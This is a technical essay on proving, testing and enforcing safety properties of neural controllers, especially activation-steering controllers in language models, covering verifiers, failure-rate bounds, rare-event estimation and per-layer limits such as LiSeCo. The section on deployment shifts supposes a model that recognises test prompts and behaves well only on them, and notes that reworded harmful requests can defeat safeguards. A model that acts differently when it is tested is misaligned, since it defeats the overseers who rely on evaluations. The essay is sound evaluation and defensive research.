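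On the box [1.5, 2], the inputs of all four ReLUs are positive, so g(x) is exactly 0.5x. The verifier can bound x² from below by its tangent at 1.75, which is 3.5x − 3.0625, and g(x)² from above by the chord 0.875x − 0.75. Subtracting gives F(x) ≥ 2.625x − 2.3125. The smallest value of this bound is 1.625, at x = 1.5, so the box is verified. The true minimum of F on the box is about 1.69. A cruder method that bounds x² and g(x)² separately by intervals gives only 1.25, because it doesn't account for both depending on the same x.

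The box [1, 1.5] contains the odd stretch, and all four ReLU inputs change sign in it. The straight lines now give an upper bound of 5.73 on g(x), although g(x) never exceeds 1.05 there. This bound is too loose to decide the box, so the verifier splits it at 1.25. The right half is easy because g(x) = 0.5x again there. The left half needs further splitting, which leaves narrower and narrower undecided boxes around the trap.

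No amount of splitting can verify the boxes between 1.04 and 1.05, because the inequality is false there. From x = 1.045, the next state is 1.05, and V rises from about 1.092 to 1.1025, so 1.045 is a counterexample.

The search in step 1 would probably have found the violation sooner. From any start between 1.03 and 1.07, small steps that lower F lead to the violation, while from other starts they lead towards zero. That range is 1% of the interval, so at least one of a thousand random starts would almost certainly fall in it.

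The verifier ends with one of three results:

- *Verified* means that every box has a positive lower bound, so the inequality holds throughout the region.
- *Falsified* means that the verifier has found a specific state where the inequality fails.
- *Unknown* means that it ran out of time with some boxes undecided.

A falsified result rules out the candidate V, but the system may still converge. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-variable system that converges to its target from every starting state, although no polynomial can serve as its Lyapunov function. The paper proves convergence on a square using a V made from a small ReLU network. In the example map, however, no V can succeed on the whole of [−2, 2], because the state 1.05 maps to itself and V cannot fall when the state stays the same.

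An unknown result is not evidence for or against the property. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for an unknown result and −150 for a wrong answer. Verifiers can give wrong answers because they are programs and can have bugs of their own. Most also reason about exact real numbers, although networks run on rounded ones.

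The neighbourhood of the target needs separate treatment because F shrinks to zero there, so even a slightly loose lower bound on it falls below zero. Many proofs leave out a small ball around the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) shows that if V falls by at least ζ at every step outside the ball, the state must still enter the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, since otherwise V would become negative.

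The form of the decrease condition matters a great deal for a network with 32 layers. For the example map on [−1, 1] and a ball of radius 0.01, V falls by only 0.000075 per step just outside the ball. The fixed-drop argument therefore guarantees that a state starting at 1 reaches the ball within about 13,300 steps, while the proportional condition with κ = 0.75 guarantees it within 7. Both bounds are correct, but only the second is useful if the loop ends at layer 32.

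### The controller alone, a bounded run and all later steps

"Verified" can describe several kinds of guarantee. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer illustrate them with a car following another that travels at constant speed. A neural network sets the rear car's acceleration based on the distance between the cars and their relative speed.

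An engineer can check the network's outputs alone and prove, for instance, that it always brakes when the gap to the car ahead is under ten metres. This doesn't rule out a crash, because braking at ten metres may be too late at high speed. The check leaves out how the cars move, which determines whether they collide.

Checking the closed loop for a bounded time does account for how the system moves. Starting from a box of possible states, a verifier computes a box that contains every state reachable in one step, then a box for the next step, and so on. Teuber and colleagues point out that such guarantees usually cover seconds, not minutes or hours, whereas a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip lasts. Approximation errors also build up, because each box must contain every state reachable from anywhere in the previous one.

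Proving safety for all time requires an invariant, which here is a set of states that the car never leaves. Teuber and colleagues start from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted accelerations in each state, and a proof, using such an invariant, that any controller obeying the envelope avoids a crash. They then verify that in every state of the invariant set, the network chooses an acceleration that the envelope permits. This check concerns only the network's outputs, but together with the earlier proof it establishes safety for all time.

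For the example map, the bounded method finds an invariant in two steps. The box [−2, 2] becomes [−1, 1.05] after one step and [−0.5, 1.05] after two. Because the third box lies inside the second, all later states stay in the second box, so the bounded check proves the bound for all time. The upper end stays at 1.05 however many steps the calculation covers, which strongly suggests that some states are not converging.

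A steering controller can need any of the three. A claim that the push never exceeds a certain length concerns only the controller. A claim that a probe's reading stays below a threshold from layer 10 to layer 32 concerns a bounded run, so it needs no invariant. A claim about every token of a conversation needs an invariant, because nobody knows in advance when the conversation will end.

### The largest systems verified so far

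Hyperlyve is among the fastest tools for this kind of proof, and Yarbrough and colleagues extended it in November 2026 to networks with several hidden layers. It requires the Lyapunov function V to be a ReLU network, which divides the state space into regions where V is exactly linear. Hyperlyve lists every region and checks each one separately, so the only curvature within a region comes from the system itself. The table gives average times for finding and verifying a Lyapunov function. The systems change continuously, so V must fall along every path.

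| System | Numbers in the state | Neural controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 seconds |
| Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection | 3 | No | 43 seconds |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic spreading over a network | 10 | No | 77 seconds |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The epidemic model has the most variables but took far less time than the arm. The arm's V had 3,010 linear regions, compared with 107 for the epidemic model's, and the arm's controller was a network with four hidden layers. When Yarbrough and colleagues supplied a valid V and timed only the check, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds for the arm and just over 3 seconds for epidemic models with 7 to 10 variables. α,β-CROWN, running on a GPU and treating each problem as a whole, did not finish any of these checks within an hour.

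A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, about 400 times as many as the state of the epidemic model. Splitting a box once along each of 10 dimensions makes 1,024 smaller boxes, which a GPU can process together, but splitting it once along each of 4,096 dimensions makes about 10¹²³³. Verifiers split selectively and rarely need every dimension. However, Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a V of their kind is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that a counterexample is easy to confirm, but every known method of ruling out all counterexamples takes exponential time in the worst case.

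Others who build these tools report the same limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests a faster GPU verifier on six systems and acknowledges in its conclusion that the computation needed for branch-and-bound (the splitting procedure above) grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable. In *SCORE* (2026), methods that pair neural Lyapunov functions with SMT solvers, which treat the condition as a logical formula to satisfy or refute, failed beyond two variables even though the test system was linear and stable by construction.

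That result is less serious than it looks, because the method that failed was a general-purpose one that made no use of the system's simplicity. Eigenvalues determine whether a linear system is stable, and a computer can calculate them for 500 variables in well under a minute. Verification methods have also progressed faster on the size of networks than on the number of variables. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replaced SMT solvers with linear bounds and verified barrier functions made from much larger networks than before.

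Verifiers also handle networks with many more than ten inputs, as long as the region is small. In a typical competition problem, the verifier must determine whether changing each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit by at most ε can alter the classification. The 2026 benchmarks included image classifiers built as transformers. But these problems concern one pass through a network and a tiny box around one image. A convergence proof has to cover a region large enough to contain the states a controller will encounter, and its condition must relate each state to the next.

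### Training a controller so that it can be verified

The main reply to the objection about scale is that engineers should train the controller and its certificate together, and choose both partly because they are easy to verify, instead of training a controller first and looking for a proof afterwards.

The most common method is *counterexample-guided training*. A learner adjusts V, and often the controller too, on a sample of states, penalizing any failed condition. A verifier then checks the whole region and adds any counterexamples to the training data. The cycle repeats until there are none. In the example map, the verifier would return the state 1.045 to the learner. No V works for that map with the current controller, so training would never finish unless the learner could also change the controller to remove the trap.

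Because the exact verifier is slow, Wu and colleagues first search for counterexamples with a fast gradient method and run the verifier only when that search finds none. Their method was the first automated one to produce provably stable controllers for two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simplified vertical take-off aircraft.

Finding a counterexample gets harder as training succeeds. For an early, poor candidate V for the robot arm, α,β-CROWN found one in under 3 seconds. For a late candidate that failed in a single region, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Hyperlyve took 13 seconds. Random tests have the same difficulty, because a sample becomes less likely to hit a remaining error as the controller gets closer to correct.

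*Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds directly. The lower bound on F is a differentiable function of the networks' weights, so the learner can adjust the weights to raise the bound above zero in each box. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that, for a drone moving in two dimensions, a model trained this way was 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

An engineer can also simplify the problem. Mandal and colleagues wanted to prove that a spacecraft would eventually dock with another. The system's state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. They cut the controller's two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs and reduced the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. After these changes they could verify that the spacecraft reaches the docking region, but the guarantee applies only to the smaller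 controller and the shorter approach.

How far this reply applies to language models depends on what the engineer can redesign. A spacecraft's equations of motion fit on a few lines, and the complicated part of the closed loop is the controller, which the engineer is free to change. In activation steering, the controller may be a single formula, and the complicated part is the dynamics, which are the layers of the language model. Steering is appealing because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Someone could train a language model to be easier to verify, but that would be a different project from steering an existing one.

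Choosing the region is also difficult. In control engineering, a joint angle between −22.5 and 22.5 degrees has a physical meaning, and every value in the range can occur. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, observe that the inputs a network receives in practice usually fill a small part of the input space, and that nobody can describe that part precisely in mathematical terms. The same applies to hidden states. A large box contains mostly vectors that no prompt would produce, and a proof could fail because of a trap among them that would never matter in use. A small box around recorded hidden states avoids this, but then someone must show that the hidden states from new prompts also fall inside it.

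The tools also present a smaller obstacle. Cordeiro and colleagues noted that the standard language for writing verifier queries could not express properties of hidden neurons. A programmer can work around this by exporting the layers after the controller as a separate network that takes the hidden state as its input. Version 2.0 of the language, which the 2026 competition introduced, also allows one query to involve several networks.

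None of this rules out proofs about vectors with 4,096 entries when the structure is simple enough. The shortest push from the previous section is u = (b − v·h)v/‖v‖². After the push, the reading along v is

v·(h + u) = v·h + (b − v·h)(v·v)/‖v‖² = b,

because v·v = ‖v‖². This holds for every hidden state h, every nonzero v and every target b, in any number of dimensions, and it takes one line where a verifier would have to split boxes. It is the kind of argument Dijkstra recommended, one that uses the structure of the formula and tries no cases at all. The guarantee lasts until the next layer, whose attention and activation functions are not linear.

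## The case for a bounded failure probability

No verifier comes close to handling 32 layers of a language model over a useful region, so some engineers ask for a weaker guarantee, a bound on how often the system fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) defend this choice in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk and that worst-case proof is neither necessary nor realistic.

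Engineers can also use a failure probability in calculations about a larger system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails or if program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers with no figure for the program often assume an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹, and conclude that they should improve C. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, so improving C is the wrong priority.

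### From n passes to a bound

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and a programmer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the upper bound on its failure probability at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996 and the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. So 300 passes support a bound of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. For 99% confidence the numerator is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61, which explains Ashmore's figure of 4.61 million successful tests for a claim of one failure in a million.

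The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this derivation, so a hidden state with 4,096 entries requires no more tests than one with a single entry. The programmer also doesn't need to know anything about the layers.

"95% confidence" describes the testing procedure, not the particular controller. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that it means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. In the example map, where the true failure probability is about 0.5%, a hundred random starts miss the trap about 60% of the time, and the programmer then correctly reports a failure probability below 3%. For a 95% chance of finding a failure, the programmer needs about 600 starts. The reported bound, 3/n for n starts, would also drop below the true rate at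 about 600 starts, so the programmer has at most about a 5% chance of reporting a false bound for this map.

The same reasoning works when some runs fail. Suppose 6 runs out of 5,000 fail, about the rate of toxic text in a steering study that a later section examines. The observed rate is 0.12%. The upper bound is the p at which 6 or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. Writing μ for the expected number of failures, 5,000p, and using the Poisson approximation, the condition is

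e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ⁶/6!) = 0.05,

which gives μ = 11.84 and p = 0.24%, twice the observed rate.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | With 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.06% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.09% |
| 6 | 11.84/n | 0.24% |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 0.34% |

A two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from 0.04% to 0.26% for 6 failures in 5,000 runs. Intervals this wide make it hard to show that a controller helps. Even if the unsteered model failed 12 times in 5,000 runs, twice as often as the steered model, the difference could be due to chance, because two systems with equal failure rates would split 18 failures at least that unevenly about 24% of the time.

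If neither of two models fails during testing, the results can't show which has the lower failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned model fails. Both failure rates are then probably below 0.15%, but 2,000 runs are too few to tell whether fine-tuning changed the rate. Detecting the change took a few hundred thousand runs.

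### Why a test suite is not a sample

The 3/n rule gives a bound of about 7% for 41 passes. But the rule doesn't apply to the 41 tests of the example map, because someone chose their starting values instead of drawing them at random. A loop could pass all 41 tests and still fail from almost every other starting value.

The rule applies only if the tests are drawn from the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs that the system will receive in use. Dong and colleagues distinguish reliability testing, which samples from this profile, from bug-finding tests, which focus on inputs that seem likely to cause failures. A suite of deliberately hard cases may overstate the failure rate. More often, a suite understates it because programmers keep changing the code until the tests pass, so a passing regression test does not count toward n.

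Choosing among controllers causes a similar bias. Suppose a programmer tries 20 settings of the gain, each of which fails on 3% of prompts, and tests each on 100 fresh prompts. Each setting has about a 5% chance of passing all 100, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 62%. If the programmer reports only the setting that passed, the claimed bound of 3% rests on a result that was likely even though every setting fails 3% of the time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes *recipe cards*, which address the same problem in model training. A card lists the number of training runs, including discarded ones, the number that missed a required standard, and the bound computed from those two counts. For a controller, the simplest remedy is to test the chosen setting again on new prompts.

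The runs must also be independent. A programmer who draws 100 prompts and generates 50 responses to each has 5,000 runs. But if the prompt largely determines whether the controller fails, there are only about 100 independent observations, and seeing no failures supports a bound of 3% instead of 0.06%.

Salako and Zhao study this with a model in which x is the failure probability and λ is the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of n passes in a row is

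(1 − x) (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ = x, the runs are independent and the probability that all n pass reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. With a failure probability of x = 1%, 300 independent runs all pass about 5% of the time. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in long clusters, 300 runs all pass 73% of the time, so passing all 300 is weak evidence even though the failure probability is the same.

Last, as Ashmore points out, running millions of tests requires an automatic oracle to judge whether each one passed. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the true failure rate can be twice the reported bound.

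### A billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such testing would take for aircraft controls, where the requirement can be a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Waiting for one failure would therefore take 1,141,550 years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

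They also considered the usual practice of fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. At 10 inputs per second, the aircraft requirement corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation of their combined failure probability assumes that they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this at such low rates.

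Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. Ashmore relies on the same distinction between these systems and software that runs continuously. One automated setup ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so 4.61 million tests would take about four hours on one core. Software that runs continuously would instead need 4.61 million hours of testing.

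A steered chat model is closer to the exception, since a developer can run many separate requests in parallel. OpenAI has checked its o1 model for deception on 100,000 synthetic prompts, according to Reichherzer and colleagues, and a sample that large could bound the failure probability at 0.003%. But even a failure probability of one in a million would mean about a thousand failures a day in a service that answers a billion requests a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 billion responses without a failure. For a controller that must keep toxic text below one response in a thousand, 3,000 such responses are enough. The Butler-Finelli argument therefore rules out statistical evidence for the most demanding claims but not for many ordinary ones.

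### What prior knowledge can add

Bayesian statisticians reply that engineers know something about p before testing begins. They express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of p, and update it with the test results. This helps only if the prior carries real information. A prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives almost exactly the 3/n rule, because after n passes the probability that p is at most b is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹.

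Suppose instead that an engineer has a proof that the system never fails and is 90% sure that its assumptions hold. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the required bound b. After n passes, the probability that the requirement holds is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ).

This reaches 95% when n is about 0.75/b, a quarter of what the 3/n rule requires. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the testing time falls from about 340,000 years to 86,000. Even with a strong prior, testing would take too long to support the claim.

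The prior may also assume more than the engineer knows. *Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses this by having the engineer state only beliefs that the evidence supports, then finding the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Salako and Zhao extend the method to dependent runs. If the engineer states only a 90% chance that p is at most b, one consistent prior puts 90% of the probability just below b and 10% just above it. Passing tests can't distinguish two nearly equal values of p, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many tests pass. To raise it, the engineer has to justify a more specific belief, such as that p is exactly zero if the proof applies.

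Verification can also produce a failure probability without sampling. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to find every action the network might choose within each cell. They then use a probabilistic model of the dynamics to compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state, assuming the worst possible action and the worst next cell at every step. They obtained useful bounds for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Like other verification methods, this one is hard to scale, and the bound is only as good as the model of the dynamics.

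### Estimating failures too rare to count

Estimating a failure probability p by counting failures takes about 1/p runs to see even one. Newer methods for language models make failures more common, measure how often they occur under those conditions, and use the result to calculate the original system's failure probability.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use activation steering to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They steer the model towards such answers, sample from the steered version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. With this technique, called *importance sampling*, a harmful answer that steering makes a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average equals the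 true rate on average, provided the steered model can produce every answer that the original can. For harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, the estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

Their direct counts also show how misleading one answer per prompt can be. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

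Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate along the direction set by fine-tuning. Their method, ALE, compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then shifts them in the reverse direction, past the original model, until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast the rate's logarithm is changing, then extrapolates the logarithm linearly back to the model of interest. It also computes an importance-sampling estimate from the same runs. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method reached rates near 10⁻⁵, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. Pernice and Aranguri had earlier extrapolated along a similar path for Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

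That is a good record, but these are estimates and lack the guarantee of the 3/n bound. The line in ALE is not guaranteed to stay straight, and it bends once failures become common. Importance sampling can miss some kinds of failure. When Reichherzer and colleagues had the model write whole functions, the functions could fail in several ways, amplification did not always reproduce all of them, and the weighted estimates were sometimes far off. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a second model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting the budget towards unfinished answers whose internal states suggest that a failure is coming.

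The methods differ more at still lower rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small transformers in which a particular output token had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ over random inputs. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of recorded hidden states avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability because it treated the parts as independent. An estimate of zero is the more dangerous error because it can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't depend on finding a bad input, since a search can never cover the whole input space.

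Other forecasts start from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, plotted on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. Their forecasts from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts in 86% of misuse cases.

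Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when a rare kind of prompt never appears in the test set. If one prompt in a hundred million defeats a model's safeguards, a million test prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. Extrapolating from the test prompts can't reveal the missing kind.

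### When use differs from the test

All these methods work only if the test inputs represent the inputs in use. If no set of inputs is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of w. The example map reaches this limit. Drawing starting values only from 1.0 to 1.1 makes those values 40 times as common as before, and the failure probability also rises 40-fold, to about 20%.

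In practice nobody knows w, and a small average difference between two distributions doesn't bound it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst-case risk, if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. This helps until people use the system for something new.

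The limit does not hold against an adversary, because someone who knows about the trap can start at 1.05 every time and make the failure rate 100%. Attacking a language model may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. One request had a probability of about 10⁻⁶ of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but the worst of its 25 rewordings had a probability of 0.19. An attacker can also repeat a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer can still bound how often one fixed method of attack works, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

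A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of test prompts, behaves well on those and otherwise fails as often as it does in use. Its failure rate in testing is then a tenth of its rate in use, and n clean runs support a bound of 30/n on the rate in use. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs on tests of the same kind supports a bound.

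Replaying real requests makes tests harder to recognise, although a developer can't safely replay a request that sends money or deletes files. Counting failures in actual use solves the sampling problem, but those failures affect real users.

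## The case for enforcing a safety limit at every step

Engineers use tests, proofs and failure rates to predict what a controller will do. Some would rather not depend on these predictions, so they add a component to the running system that checks the state against a limit at every step and corrects any violation.

Suppose the error in the example map must stay between −1 and 1 after the first step. A programmer can guarantee this, whatever g is, by adding a line that replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below −1 with −1. Proving that the limit holds requires no knowledge of the trap. The added line also happens to remove the trap, since a run that starts at 1.05 moves to 1, and the error then halves at every step.

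Enforcing a safety limit at every step is easy when the program can overwrite the error. A car's safety system can't overwrite the car's position, so it has to brake early, and it needs a model of how cars move to know how early. Steering a language model resembles both cases, because a hook can write any vector into the hidden state, but the limit people care about usually concerns the text, which the model produces later.

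### LiSeCo's limit on a probe's score

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, enforces its limit on the hidden state. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, train a linear probe for each layer. The probe has one weight vector for non-toxic text and one for toxic text. If w is the first minus the second, the toxicity score of a hidden state x is

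s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(w·x)).

A higher reading w·x means a lower score. The developer chooses a threshold p, and the controller must keep s(x) at or below p at every layer. Rearranging the inequality gives

w·x ≥ ln(1/p − 1),

so the allowed states are those on one side of a flat boundary. If x is on the wrong side, the smallest correction goes straight to the boundary:

θ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x) w / ‖w‖².

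When the score is too high, the shortest-push formula from the earlier sections gives θ, with ln(1/p − 1) as the target reading. If x already meets the limit, θ is zero.

For example, let w = (3, 4), x = (−1, 0) and p = 0.1. The reading is −3, so the score is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The target reading is ln 9 ≈ 2.197, and the correction is (2.197 + 3)/25 times (3, 4), or about (0.62, 0.83). The corrected state, about (−0.38, 0.83), has a reading of ln 9, so its score is exactly 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

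A unit test can confirm this result for any given state, and the one-line proof for the shortest push covers all of them. That proof doesn't mention the network's layers at all. The next layer may turn the corrected state into one with a score of 0.99, but the controller will then correct that state too. For a 32-layer network that no existing tool can verify, this is a great advantage. It is also cheap, since the time per token rose by only 8% to 17% in the three models that Cheng and colleagues tested. (Each correction is the smallest for its own layer, which doesn't make the total over all layers the smallest possible.)

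Cheng and colleagues describe the output as guaranteed "in probability" to stay in the allowed region, but the inequality s(x) ≤ p holds with certainty. The probability is the score itself, the probe's estimate of how likely the text is to be toxic. A developer who takes p = 0.1 to mean that at most one text in ten will be toxic is assuming, beyond what the theorem covers, that the probe is *calibrated*, meaning that about one in ten states with a score of 0.1 lead to toxic text.

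### Probe scores and toxic text in three models

Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on 30,000 human-labelled online comments, half of them toxic. They used the hidden state at the last token of each comment and kept a fifth of the comments for validation. Each model then continued prompts taken from web text by up to 50 tokens, at several values of p. A separate classifier, trained on tweets, labelled a text toxic if it gave a probability of toxicity above 0.5. The main results come from prompts that the unsteered model had continued with toxic text, 25 for Llama and 37 for each of the other two models.

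| Model | Probe accuracy on comments | Correlation of probe and outside scores | Did p bound the toxic share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86.0% | 0.38 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.2% | 0.20 | No |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 0.06 (not significant) | No |

The controller kept the probe scores below p in all three models, as designed, and smaller values of p generally led to fewer toxic texts. But on Llama and Pythia, the share of texts the outside classifier called toxic was larger than p. The theorem was correct and the controller worked, but p did not limit the share of toxic texts as a user would expect.

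The probe with the highest accuracy had the weakest correlation with the outside scores. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that accuracy on a set of comments is a poor predictor of whether the limit will also work on generated text.

A probe that is accurate on nearly every state the network produces by itself can still misjudge the states that the controller creates. Suppose a text is toxic whenever the first of the hidden state's two entries is below −0.2. In ordinary text the two entries usually rise and fall together, so a probe that uses both is accurate. The correction above moves the state from (−1, 0) to about (−0.38, 0.83), and the probe's score drops from 0.95 to 0.1. But the first entry is still below −0.2, so the text is still toxic. More than half of the correction went into the second entry, which accompanies toxicity but does not cause it.

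The gap may have other causes. The probes were trained on complete comments, but the controller applies them at every token of an unfinished text. The outside classifier also makes mistakes, and people who label tweets may apply a different standard from people who label comments, so some of the disagreement may not come from errors in the probes.

Mistral's good result may partly reflect degraded text. For the one prompt whose continuations the paper prints at every setting, Mistral's text broke down into strings of quotation marks at p = 0.01 and p = 0.1. Such text is unlikely to count as toxic, but a developer wants text that is coherent as well as harmless. In the authors' blind ratings, LiSeCo's text stayed fairly natural overall but became less natural with a stricter p, most visibly in Mistral. The sample of 37 Mistral texts was also too small to confirm a limit of 1%. Even if none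 of them had been toxic, the 95% upper bound on the toxic share would have been about 8%.

### Barriers on text and on hidden states

Other groups enforce the barrier condition from the case for proof, which limits how fast a measure of safety may fall. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply it to the text itself. A sentiment classifier gives each text a score h, which is positive when the classifier rates the text as more positive than negative or neutral. Before the model picks a token, a filter adds each candidate to the text and allows it only if

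h(new text) ≥ γ h(current text),

where γ is between 0 and 1. With a current score of 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the new score must be at least 0.2. If the opening has a score of zero or more, so does every later text, by induction. The filter then rescales the model's probabilities over the allowed tokens, which is the smallest change that meets the condition by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

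CBF-LLM needs no approximate model of the next step, because the next text is the current text with a token added. But it shows the same gap as LiSeCo. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) had a separate language model, GPT-5-mini, rate how positive the texts were from 0 to 1. The average was 0.24 without the filter and only 0.35 to 0.39 with γ between 0 and 0.8, although the filter's own score stayed above zero. With γ = 1, which forbids the score from ever falling, the rating reached 0.66, but the text became less natural, and one sample ended in a run of hashtags including "#lovely #fun #easter". The classifier had learned from whole texts, and the filter also blocks sentences that start negatively and end positively, such as the paper's example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!"

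*ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines its barrier on the hidden state, as the logarithm of how much more common that state is among good examples than among bad ones. The controller takes a series of small steps, each in the direction that raises the barrier fastest at the current point. Adding an ordinary steering vector amounts to one large step. ODESteer beat earlier steering methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers.

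Its guarantee is narrower than it may sound, because "time" in its equations is the strength of the steering applied to one hidden state. Forward invariance therefore means only that a state in the desirable region stays there as the steering gets stronger. It doesn't guarantee that the state will stay there when the remaining layers process it. Zhao and colleagues also state, in what they call a simplified form of the standard theorem, that every state will eventually enter the region if the barrier always rises. That doesn't follow in general, because the barrier's value can rise forever from −2 towards −1 without reaching 0.

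Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, do try to account for the next token. They train a small neural network b to separate safe from unsafe hidden states at layer 20. At each token where the condition fails, the controller takes the change from the previous hidden state to the current one and replaces it with the nearest change u for which

∇b·u + αb ≥ 0.

This assumes that over a single token the hidden state moves in a straight line that the controller can choose. Tran and colleagues don't claim that the assumption describes a whole response, and the controller checks again at every token. In their main experiments α is 0.01, so if a state is already unsafe, the condition requires the violation to shrink by only about 1% per token. Halving it could take about 70 tokens, whereas LiSeCo would remove the whole violation at once.

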